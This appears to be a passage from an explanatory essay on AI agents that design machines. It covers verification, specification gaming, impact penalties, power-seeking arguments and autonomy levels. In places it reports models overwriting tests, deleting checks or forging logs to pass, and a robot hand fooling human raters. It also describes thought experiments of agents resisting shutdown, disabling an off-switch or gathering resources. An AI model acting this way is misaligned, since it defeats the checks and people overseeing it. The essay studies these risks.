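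One winch could complete 3,000 trials in 50 hours if raising and lowering the box takes a minute. But these trials all use the same copy of the winch, so they reveal very little about whether the next copy has a weak gear. They also aren't strictly independent, because each lift wears the winch a little.

A redesign can make the count invalid. If the agent changes the gear ratio after 2,900 clean lifts, those lifts are still evidence about the hook, but much weaker evidence about the gears, and the new ratio also changes the forces on the frame. Engineers can keep some of the record if they can show which parts of the machine the change doesn't affect. This is difficult in a design loop because the design changes often. When Grok repaired its simulated door latch, one revision fixed the catch but made the latch overlap the faceplate.

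When an agent tests many designs, passing every trial is weaker evidence that a design is reliable. A design that fails 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of passing 30 trials in a row. If an agent tries 100 such designs, about four will pass all 30 trials, and a person who sees only those four could think they are reliable. The chosen design therefore needs new trials after the search ends.

### Checking a shape while it changes

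It would take less work to prevent unsafe designs in the first place. In January 2026, MIT News' *Generative AI tool helps 3D print personal items that sustain daily use* described MechStyle, a system that does this for decorated objects. A user might upload a 3D model of a wall hook and ask for it to look like a cactus. A generative model then reshapes the surface. In the researchers' study, only about 26% of objects stayed structurally viable after reshaping without further checks. With a simulation to detect weak spots, as many as 100% did.

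The paper behind it, *MechStyle* (Faruqi, Nisser and colleagues, 2025), explains the method. The generative model changes the shape in 200 small steps. At some of these steps, an FEA program simulates dropping the object from 1.5 m onto a hard surface and calculates the stress s at each point. The simplest version of the feedback then multiplies the next movement of that point by

1 − s/σ

where σ is the highest stress the system allows. A point at half the limit moves half as far as the style would require, and a point at the limit stays where it is. The system sets σ at a fifth of the stress at which the plastic deforms permanently, which amounts to a safety factor of 5.

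Each step takes under three seconds on average, but each simulation takes more than four and a half minutes, so simulating every step would take about 15.5 hours. The most successful versions therefore simulate again only when the surface has moved enough to matter, and they monitor highly stressed areas most closely. Faruqi and colleagues tested 30 popular objects in six styles, for a total of 180 combinations. Between 80.2% and 100% of the results were viable, depending on the version, and the feedback caused no statistically significant loss of style.

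The result supports checking during generation, but "viable" here means that an object survives a simulated drop. The researchers printed some of the objects but report no physical drop tests. The same simulation guided the shapes and graded them, so any error in it would affect both. A drop is also an odd test for a wall hook, which mostly has to hold a coat for years without bending, so a hook could pass this verification and still fail validation. The researchers acknowledge that a drop may not represent normal use, while MIT News writes more confidently of objects that can sustain everyday use.

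MechStyle also starts from objects that already work. According to MIT News, it can't yet strengthen an unsound model and returns an error message instead. The original hook can already bear its load, so the system only has to preserve that strength. An agent that invents a machine from a physical goal has no working design to start from.

### Where a check can be almost exact

Digital chips show how much a good existing design can help. OpenAI reports that its models rewrote parts of Jalapeño, the company's AI chip, reducing the area of the basic logic cells by about 13% in one unit and 10% in another. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI also claims improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area over heavily optimised designs in AMD's main graphics processor. AMD has sent a design with some of the changes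 for manufacturing. These are OpenAI's own figures, but the Jalapeño changes have worked in a real chip.

The model could make such changes because it used tools from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, to check that each rewrite kept the circuit's behaviour. OpenAI doesn't describe the checks in detail. The standard technique is equivalence checking, which tries to prove that two circuits give the same output for every possible input.

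For example, one circuit calculates (a AND b) OR (a AND c) with three logic gates, and another calculates a AND (b OR c) with two. Each input is 0 or 1, so there are eight combinations, and checking all eight shows that the circuits agree. Larger circuits have too many combinations to try them all. Two 32-bit numbers form 2⁶⁴ pairs, which would take almost 600 years to try at a billion per second. The checker instead joins the two circuits' outputs with a gate that gives 1 only when they differ, then uses logical reasoning to search for any input that produces a 1. Any input it finds is an exact example of the fault, and if it proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent. Circuits with memory are harder, because the checker also has to match their stored values and allow for outputs that arrive at different times.

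Exact methods can check logic gates because each gate works with only two values and its behavior is fully specified. These methods have no direct counterpart for a machine with friction and wear. The force between a winch's cord and drum, for example, can take any value in a range, and it changes with dust, temperature and the number of lifts. Two winches built to the same drawing behave differently, and a single winch behaves differently in its fifth year than in its first. Exact methods can still check some parts of a machine, such as the logic that stops the motor when a guard is open.

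Even for chips, a proof holds only if the physical gates behave like the logic gates it assumes. An equivalence checker would have found that some cells in Thompson's evolved circuit had no connection to the output and could be removed, but the real circuit worked less well without them. Chip designers avoid this problem by following strict rules and checking timing and power separately. Synopsys (2026) reports that AMD still used simulation alongside Synopsys's formal tools to verify the MI455X graphics processor.

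Verification is also weaker when there is no original design to compare against. In another test, OpenAI asked its models either to speed up two existing processor designs or to design new ones from written requirements. All five models scored higher with the written requirements, possibly because they could leave out features of the originals that the requirements didn't mention, such as performance counters and some instructions. These designs passed the simulation checks but would have been useless to someone who needed the missing instructions.

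### Proving things about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want similarly strong evidence for AI systems that act in the physical world. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, covers any output of an AI system, which would include the design of a machine. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the output.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that a load never falls faster than 10 cm per second.
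- A verifier proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model may contain ranges instead of exact values. For example, to check that the winch's motor can always raise the box, the model might specify that the box weighs at most 2.2 kg, the cord is at most 5 mm thick, the motor supplies at least 0.045 N·m, and at least 60% of its work gets through the gears. In the worst case, the load exerts a torque of 21.6 N × 0.0225 m, or 0.486 N·m, but 15-to-1 gears deliver only 0.405 N·m, so the verifier rejects the winch even though it worked on its first trial. With 20-to-1 gears, the worst case is 0.54 N·m, and the proof covers every box, cord and motor within the ranges, which no number of prototype tests could do.

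The proof is correct for its world model, which contains only one layer of cord. But if the cord winds over itself, the second layer lies up to 2.75 cm from the drum's axis, the load torque rises to 0.59 N·m, and the winch stalls.

The main objection to the proposal is that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers' models of physical things give estimates, never guarantees. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. A formal tool showed that the software was free of certain internal faults, but it proved nothing about parachutes, broken transistors or the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops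 software-testing tools, makes the same point in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he says the proposal has "just moved [the problem] around a bit" without solving it.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection, replying that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But for a model that is wrong in at most one lift in 1,000, the formula guarantees only about a 5% probability that 3,000 lifts will all be safe. Getting ε low enough, and showing that it is, brings back the problem of counting trials.

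A later defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a world model needs to be sound rather than exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. The paper also recommends a monitor that compares the running system with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup when the two don't match. For the winch, this could be a sensor that detects when the motor is working too hard and stops it while the ratchet holds the box. The monitor would catch the second layer of cord even though nobody had foreseen it. But this works only for machines that can stop safely, and a chair that climbs stairs may not be able to do so in the middle of a step.

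The objection seems weaker for simple machines than for some of the proposal's other uses. Dickson's most persuasive examples are about predicting what a new virus would do to a human body, and a winch is far easier to model. But when nobody has built the machine before, it is hard to know what the model leaves out, and those omissions matter more than the exact value of the friction. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that verifiers can analyse, then correct them when they don't match reality. This could leave fewer gaps in the models, although some would be discovered only after something had gone wrong.

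Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme on these ideas, which Dalrymple launched. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems under software control and moved the programme's focus to cybersecurity. ARIA says it did this because AI advanced faster than expected, so the change doesn't show that the world models failed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that feedback comes much faster in information technology. That is a sensible reason to change direction, but the change also means less new evidence about physical machines.

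### Whether people can keep up

Human engineers currently fill many of the gaps these methods leave. They notice a missing load case or ask what happens if the cord piles up. If agents can produce designs in hours, there may soon be far more designs than engineers can review.

Nora Ammann, who now runs the ARIA programme, writes in its updated plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI-written software is already outgrowing review methods developed for human authors. She suggests that machines should do most of the checking, while people concentrate on the specifications and assumptions behind it. The plan is a funder's case for its own programme, not a measurement, but the experiments of 2025 and 2026 give her view some support.

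OpenAI describes its work with AMD as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. That pace is plausible because software could check whether each rewrite preserved the circuit's behaviour. Work on physical machines is much slower. In *RoboBuilder*, for example, building each toy-sized robot by hand took nearly two hours on average.

Automatic tests can reduce the number of designs that people have to review, but the remaining ones may be harder to judge. Testing in simulation will already have removed most of the obvious mistakes, leaving the faults that the tests missed, as could happen with the alarm clock whose full sequence the agent never ran. A reviewer short of time could easily trust the long list of passed tests and not notice that one is missing.

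Ammann's division of labour would help with this. An engineer can read a page of load cases and assumptions much faster than a complete CAD model, and the same page can cover many versions of a winch. But a new kind of machine needs a new page, and writing it takes the most thought. People could also restrict agents to parts and joints with a known record, so only the new combination needs close study. This would make review easier but shrink the design space.

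Neither measure speeds up the physical tests. If an agent can redesign the winch in ten minutes, a 50-hour endurance test makes sense only after the agent has stopped redesigning it.

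## Whether a physical goal can be stated safely

Engineers verify a machine against its stated requirements, and when an agent designs the machine, most of those requirements come from one short request. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) shows how much such a request can leave out. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in the robot's path. If the robot gets a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

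If a robot's goal covers only the box it has to move, it has no reason to protect anything else in the room, and it may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain. The designer can add a penalty for breaking a vase, but nobody can list everything the robot shouldn't disturb, and it might still short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues expect such side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room may already reflect what people want.

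That robot can choose only how it moves. An agent that designs machines has many more options, so its goal leaves more unspecified. For example, the winch that raises a 2 kg box by 60 cm has to hang from something. The request doesn't rule out hanging it from a sprinkler pipe or running the cord across a doorway.

### Three kinds of failure

Specification gaming means meeting the stated goal in a way its author did not want. If the winch's score is the greatest height the box reaches, a spring that flings the box 60 cm into the air gets full marks. An agent can also exploit an error in the simulator, for example by designing a drum that passes through its own frame. A side effect is a change to the world that is not part of the goal. For example, the winch might lift the box correctly but break a sprinkler pipe above it.

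Building the machine usually shows which failure has occurred:

| Failure | Source of the problem | What the real machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The goal or its score | Meets the stated goal in the unwanted way |
| Exploiting the simulator | The simulated physics | Fails |
| Side effect | Something the goal leaves out | Does the job and damages something else |

The failures also need different repairs. Ruling out the spring requires a better-worded goal, while stopping the drum from passing through the frame requires more accurate physics. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes gaming an objective from exploiting weaknesses in the environment. In practice, how a failure is classified can depend on the repair chosen. When simulated soldiers in a computer game ran out of bounds so that the game's built-in program would fight for them,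 the researchers could have changed either the game's boundary or its scoring.

### Creatures that fell over

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Karl Sims first scored his virtual creatures on land by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or snake-like movements. Instead, they became tall and rigid and scored well by falling over, and some added a somersault to travel further. To prevent this, Sims had to give each creature time to settle before scoring began.

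Rewriting a score can also open a new loophole. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump, so he scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height of the block that started closest to the ground, which should have ruled out towers. The next winners had a heavy head on top of a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which improved the best scores almost tenfold without jumping.

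A score can also omit something so obvious that no expert would think to include it. In another case, an evolutionary search designed a set of lenses that did twice as well as two kinds of design an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal, but one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Testing real hardware doesn't prevent this. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors. The target was 25,000 cycles per second, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Oscillation was so unlikely to arise by chance that Layzell also had to reward the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

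But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had become radio receivers that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. The signals were stable for the two milliseconds of the test, long enough to score well. Like Thompson's evolved circuit, these circuits depended on physical effects that designers normally exclude. Some of the real oscillators also stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

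Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't measure how often evolution produces such surprises. They think the most common cause is probably a gap between what researchers wanted and what they selected for. They run these searches themselves, so their opinion is informed, but nobody has counted the cases.

### Errors in simulated physics

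Some of Sims's creatures also evolved to exploit errors in his simulator. It calculated movement in steps, and the errors grew when something moved fast, so some swimmers shot through the water by twitching small body parts. Other creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air.

Soft robots in a later simulator exploited a shortcut meant to save computing time. The simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, so evolution produced robots with very few cells, whose lowest parts could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those parts out, and the repeated pushes gave the robots free energy to vibrate across the floor.

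For an engineer, the most worrying of these cases is the control software that Robert Feldt evolved in 1997 for a system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier, using a cable attached to two drums. The score favoured low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once because the evolved software exploited a numerical error. Any force too large for the program to store came out as zero, so a setting that would have wrecked the aircraft could get a perfect score.

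### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Language models have not ended these problems. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used a language model to design solar panels that stand up from a flat roof to catch more morning and evening sun. The model read a program that generated a structure, along with the structure's performance, and wrote a modified program. A simulator traced sunlight through a space 20 m long, 20 m wide and 10 m high on a June day in Boston, and each structure's score was the energy it collected.

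The first search found structures about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but their panels floated in mid-air, which let light pass underneath. The simulator calculated light and shadow but not gravity. The researchers' coding agent noticed the problem and proposed a check that starts with the panels on the ground and follows shared corners from one panel to the next. If the check can't reach every panel, the structure gets a heavy penalty.

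The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator missed the tiny gaps between them, so light passed through solid material and several panels collected the same sunlight. After another round of repairs, the search found physically valid designs. One produced 2.9% more energy than a human-designed open cube with the same panel area. Another produced 88.8% as much energy as the cube with 40% less panel area.

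This closely parallels the older cases and involves the kind of system the proposal depends on. The model's knowledge surely includes the fact that unsupported panels fall, but the search still kept the floating ones because they scored well. The repairs came from inspecting suspicious designs, whereas *RoboBuilder*'s corrections came from films of real robots failing. A floating panel is easy to spot by inspection, but an error that looks plausible could be missed.

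Agents that write software have also interfered with the tests. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) summarises reports from 2025 in which models that had learned by trial and error overwrote tests, deleted checks, replaced scoring functions or ended a program early to get a passing score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) includes similar tricks among its categories, such as forging a marker of a completed step or inventing the intermediate files that the step should have produced. A design agent also works with files and programs, so it could, for example, write a log of an endurance test that never ran.

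These cases concern software and don't show that agents commonly cheat when they design machines. In FunCADBench, Grok disclosed that it had shortened its screwdriver test. Grading was also separate from design, a sensible precaution for any design loop.

There is much less evidence about side effects. The simulators in these experiments contain only the machine, its load and an obstacle or two, so a design can damage almost nothing else. An agent could pass every test in FunCADBench without showing whether it would avoid damaging its surroundings, for example by hanging a winch from a sprinkler pipe.

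### Rules, questions and preferences

The simplest remedy is an explicit constraint, such as "attach nothing to the pipes" or "keep the cord out of the doorway". Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues think constraints work well when people know exactly what the system must avoid (*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, 2018). The solar search needed several. But a general constraint can forbid too much. A rule against all irreversible changes would protect the vase but also stop a robot from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

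An agent can also ask the user when a goal is unclear. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that throws away sweet wrappers but puts a stray phone aside and asks whether anyone has lost it. People will only answer so many questions, so the robot has to choose the ones that matter. The user may also not know the answer if the machine is unfamiliar, as when someone who has never seen a friction drive is asked how close to the curtains it can safely run.

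Approval is also a poor substitute for a test. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched short videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the one where it looked closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A user who approves a machine from a picture could make the same mistake.

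A third approach is for the system to learn what people want and treat the request as incomplete evidence of it. In inverse reward design, for example, the system assumes that the designer chose the goal with certain situations in mind, and it becomes cautious in others. Another method treats the state of the room as evidence, since an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that both methods assume the true goal is a weighted sum of known features, which is a strong assumption.

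The system would also have to learn how much each thing matters. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that trying to save someone's life justifies knocking over a vase but not an inhabited building.

Language models have an advantage here because their training text contains many remarks about vases, pipes and people's feet, so they don't need thousands of trials to learn that a flooded workshop is bad. But they may not use this knowledge. In LMBuild, agents often failed to work out what a short request implied, even about the object itself.

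### Penalties on impact

Instead of listing everything that matters, designers can penalise large changes in general. Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward for a step as

r − β · d(x; b)

Here r is the reward for the task, x is the state of the world after the step, b is a baseline state, d measures how much x differs from b, and β sets the weight of that difference.

Their measure, relative reachability, penalises an action for closing off possibilities. The reachability R(x; y) is 1 if the world is already in state y, 0 if the agent can never get it there from x, and otherwise usually lower the more steps it takes. For n possible states s₁ to sₙ, the penalty is the average loss of reachability:

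d(x; b) = [max(R(b; s₁) − R(x; s₁), 0) + … + max(R(b; sₙ) − R(x; sₙ), 0)] / n

Suppose a room has ten possible states, the vase is whole in five of them, and the number of steps needed to reach a state doesn't matter. If the agent could reach all ten states at first, breaking the vase makes five unreachable, so the penalty is 5/10, or 0.5. Carrying the box around the vase leaves all ten reachable, so the penalty is 0.

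Averaging over many states makes the penalty depend on the amount of damage. A cruder rule, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. It also fails in a small test world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), where an agent has to push a box out of its way. The short route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, while the longer route leaves it where the agent can push it back. The cruder rule gives both pushes the maximum penalty because the agent can't exactly restore both the box's position and its own. Relative reachability gives the push into the corner a higher penalty because it makes more states unreachable.

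Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues proposed, measures changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty and the adjusted reward are

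penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / [Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)]

For example, suppose the agent could expect 4 points on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another if it did nothing. An action changes these to 2 and 7. The penalty is 2 + 1 = 3, and dividing by 10 gives 0.3. With λ at 0.67, the action reduces the reward by about 0.2 points.

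The increase from 6 to 7 counts against the action because Turner and colleagues don't want the agent to gain abilities unnecessarily. If only losses were penalized, an agent that hid in a factory to avoid being switched off would not be penalized, because staying on would let it achieve more of almost any goal.

### What to compare with

Both methods depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the room's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it.

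Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted causes a different problem. Suppose the agent's job is to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the saved vase counts as a lasting change. To undo that change, the agent can collect its reward, then put the vase back on the belt and let it break. To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and calculate what would happen afterwards in both cases.

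Doing nothing isn't always harmless. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. For a winch without a ratchet, letting go of the controls is the most dangerous action.

In the experiments, the methods worked in very small grid worlds with one crate, vase or person to protect. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough for the agent to avoid a side effect nobody had described to it. But their simplest version failed a test in which the agent could disable its off-switch, because the effect came too late for a one-step comparison to detect. Krakovna and colleagues say their method is not a complete solution, since there may be bad incentives they haven't considered.

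Scaling such a penalty up to machine design would be difficult. Nobody can list all the states of a workshop, and a winch may do its damage years after the agent has finished. Delivering a CAD file changes almost nothing in itself, so a useful penalty would have to apply to the machine's predicted effects. That would require a simulator that includes the pipes, the doorway and the people, and an error in the simulator could hide the damage.

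### Choosing the weight

Suppose an agent has a quick plan and a careful one. The quick plan hangs the winch from the sprinkler pipe and is worth 10 points, with an impact of 6. The careful plan uses a free-standing frame and is worth 8 points, with an impact of 1. Doing nothing is worth 0 and has no impact. If w is the weight on impact, the scores are 10 − 6w, 8 − w and 0.

| Weight w | Quick plan | Careful plan | Doing nothing | Choice |
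|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 0 | Quick |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 | Careful |
| 9 | −44 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |

The careful plan scores higher than the quick one when 8 − w > 10 − 6w, which means w > 0.4, and higher than doing nothing when w < 8. The agent therefore chooses the careful plan only for weights between 0.4 and 8. At lower weights it takes the quick plan and endangers the pipe, and at higher weights it leaves the box on the floor.

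Turner and colleagues' experiments show that λ has an upper limit. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode. This also ended the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, so the adjusted reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal.

They suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In the example, the agent would do nothing until the weight fell below 8 and would then choose the careful plan, long before the quick plan became attractive. This works well if someone stops lowering the weight there, but it also requires a careful plan to exist. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that some side effects are unavoidable, giving the example of a robot that may dirty a rug by pushing a box over it. If every way of raising the box had an impact of 6, somebody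 would have to decide whether the lift was worth that impact.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight automatically while the system runs and gives a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. That guarantee could suit frequent mistakes that people can detect and correct, but it is less reassuring for a machine whose first failure could kill someone.

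### Small tasks and capable optimisers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that a sufficiently capable optimiser could make even a small physical task dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a system whose goal is to make a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it always has a reason to count again, build better sensors or make some spares. Yudkowsky has made a similar point with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which has to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop.

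Suppose the system designing the winch gets 1 point if the box is up at noon and 0 otherwise. One winch succeeds with probability 0.999, and adding a second winch, a private power supply and a locked door raises this to 0.9999. If these additions don't lower its score in some other way, the system will choose them, because 0.9999 is more than 0.999. The same reasoning favours acquiring more materials and energy and preventing people from switching the system off, since any of these could remove another small chance of failure. A weak system can't do much about such chances, but a very capable one could find ways to reduce them that nobody had thought to forbid.

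Yudkowsky gives the example of asking a system to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. No laboratory can do this, so the system would have to invent much of the technology itself. He thinks the ability to do that would be dangerous in general, however modest the request.

An impact penalty helps only if the system can't find plans that the penalty misjudges. In the earlier example, suppose the measure overlooks the pipe and gives the quick plan an impact of 1 instead of 6. The quick plan then scores 10 − w and the careful plan scores 8 − w, so the quick plan wins at every weight. An optimiser that examines millions of plans is quite likely to find one like this, just as the search for solar panels found the gaps in its simulator.

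The reply is that people can limit the task and how much effort the system puts into it. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI systems can do useful work as services with bounded tasks, resources and time. In the winch example, extra precautions raise the probability of success by only 0.0009, so a penalty of 0.001 points for taking them outweighs the gain. Amodei and colleagues also suggest giving an agent a limited budget of impact. A person can then review the design before anyone builds it, and limiting the system's access to machines reduces what it can do without approval.

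These measures weaken the worry, which depends on a system continuing to optimise one score without limit. But a budget limits only the quantities its author thought to include. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a button that cuts the power to a million houses and takes almost no time, energy or material to press. Similarly, review protects people only from dangers that the reviewer can recognise.

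The evidence supports parts of each position. Evolutionary searches and language models have repeatedly found high-scoring designs that nobody wanted, so it is well established that optimisers exploit gaps in their instructions. There is far less evidence that a design agent with a small task would gather resources or resist interruption. In FunCADBench, GPT-6 Astra usually gave up early when the only feedback was that its designs had failed, which is not how a relentless optimiser would behave. But the experiment gave it few resources to gather and no reason to resist anyone, so the result is little evidence of how a much more capable system with wider access would behave.

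In support of the reply, the redesigned stent and FunCADBench's working mechanisms all came from runs with strict limits, which is practical evidence that bounded tasks can still be useful. Such limits, together with review, seem adequate for a winch that today's agents design and an engineer can understand. These results don't show that the same limits would contain a system whose designs no reviewer could follow.

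Researchers could get better evidence on side effects from a fairly inexpensive experiment. They could put a pipe, a vase and a sleeping cat in the simulated workshop without mentioning them in the request, then count how many each agent's machine damages. Repeating this with stronger models and larger budgets would show whether the damage falls as the models' common sense improves or rises as they find more ways to reach the goal.

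## Whether the system should build and act by itself

Limits on a design agent work only if something enforces them, and what can enforce them depends on the equipment the agent controls. If the agent can only write files, a person has to build what it designs and can refuse, but an agent that also controls a printer and a robot arm could build the machine overnight, with nobody in the workshop to stop it.

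### From a file to an unattended loop

A system's freedom to choose a design is different from its freedom to act on it. One system might choose between a ramp and a winch but only hand over a drawing, while another might adjust only the radius of a winch's drum but build every version itself. Freedom to act has roughly five levels, and each removes a check that people used to make.

| What the system does | In the case of the winch | The check that disappears |
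|---|---|---|
| Delivers a file | The workshop receives a CAD model and a parts list | An engineer works through the design while drawing it |
| Orders parts | It buys the motor, the cord and the gears | A buyer asks why such a small winch needs such a big motor |
| Runs the fabrication equipment | It prints and assembles the drum and frame | A machinist notices that a wall is too thin |
| Operates the finished machine | It lifts the first box | An operator looks for bystanders and keeps a hand near the switch |
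| Repeats the whole loop unattended | After a failed lift, it redesigns the winch and tries again | Somebody decides after a failure whether to go on |

Verifying the design isn't the buyer's or the machinist's job, so a company that automates their work may not realise that it has removed a check. The levels also differ in how easily people can undo a mistake. A workshop can return an unnecessary motor, but it can't undo an injury if a robot drops a box on someone's foot. A system can skip levels, as MIT's chair-building system does by running a robot arm without ordering anything.

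Researchers have drawn up similar scales for automated science. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels and recommends reporting autonomy separately from capability, reliability and risk. The A-Lab shows why this separation matters. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) uses it as an example of the highest level because its loop ran without human supervision, but other chemists rejected the lab's claim to have made new materials. The paper also calls full autonomy an unacceptable operational risk at national facilities with many users, where failures are expensive and every user brings a different experiment. A workshop that builds a new machine each week has the same variety of work, though its failures may not be as expensive.

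### The case for keeping design and action apart

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could work as a tool. By his definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, a tool AI calculates which action would best serve a given aim, then explains the result, the likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent AI makes the same calculation and carries out the action. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could, though he still does the driving. By his definition, a language model that designs a winch, tests it in simulation and delivers a CAD file is still a tool.

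Drexler's proposal for bounded AI services is a broader version of this idea. He argued that very capable AI doesn't have to be a single mind that pursues goals in the world, because separate services can do separate jobs. For the winch, one service could propose ten designs, another could look for hazards, and a third could estimate costs. A person would then choose a design, and an ordinary workshop would build it. The service that proposes designs would have no way to buy a second winch or lock the door, so the worry about small goals and excessive precautions would apply much less. Drexler also doubts that competition will force people to hand over their most important decisions, since such decisions usually leave time to compare options.

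But if a reviewer can't follow the design, the workshop carries out the system's plan almost as faithfully as a robot would. Gwern adds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system that only answers questions might manipulate its users, and that people can misuse even a safe system.

### The case for closing the loop

Gwern mainly argues that agents will outcompete tools. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* summarises this as the claim that systems limited to computation will be less intelligent and less efficient. A system that acts can choose the experiment that would teach it most and run it without waiting for somebody else, as a tool must. Customers also tend to prefer a finished winch to a design file for one.

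Physical trials improve designs, as films of failed robots did in *RoboBuilder*. But people built and filmed those robots, so the agents could learn from the trials without controlling any equipment. The argument for letting a system build and test its own designs is therefore mostly about cost and speed.

Suppose an agent redesigns the winch in 10 minutes, and printing, assembly and testing take five hours. If a person has to approve each version during an eight-hour day, two rounds can start each day, and ten rounds take five working days. Without approvals, the system can run around the clock and finish ten rounds in a little over two days. The difference matters to a company in a hurry, but it is smaller than one might expect because printing is slow too.

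### A laboratory that crushes what it prints

The best example of what a closed loop can achieve comes from Boston University. Snapp, Verdier and colleagues (2024), in *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership*, looked for plastic structures that absorb as much energy as possible when something crushes them, as good protective padding should. The force must never exceed the level that would damage whatever the padding protects. They therefore measured efficiency as

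K = W / σ

where σ is the highest stress allowed and W is the energy that each unit of volume absorbs before the stress exceeds σ. With a limit of 2 MPa, a perfect structure would absorb 2 joules per cubic centimetre, and one that absorbs 1.5 joules has an efficiency of 75%.

Five 3D printers made the structures, and a robot arm carried each one to a scale, a camera and a press. A program chose the next design by Bayesian optimisation, which uses all earlier results to predict how untested designs will perform and how uncertain each prediction is. It could vary 11 dimensions of a hollow tube and choose from seven plastics. The laboratory ran about 50 experiments a day and completed 25,387, of which 13,250 gave valid data. The best structure reached 75.2%, compared with 71.8% for balsa wood, the previous record holder. (Further copies of the same design averaged 73.1%, so the record owes something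 to one lucky copy.)

Simulation could not have replaced these trials, because the researchers could not calculate quickly or accurately enough how a collapsing tube buckles, deforms permanently and presses against itself.

Although the campaign's loop could run without people, Snapp and colleagues report that the large improvements typically came from luck or human intervention. The record rose from 45% to 55% after the team gave the program more informative measurements. Later, the team noticed that many plastic parts were failing a height check because the robot deformed them when it removed them from a warm print bed. After the team let the bed cool first, the record rose from 60% to 68%. Without this change, the laboratory might have kept rejecting good designs because its robot had damaged the parts. A later change to the program's predictions raised the record from 70.6% to 75.2%.

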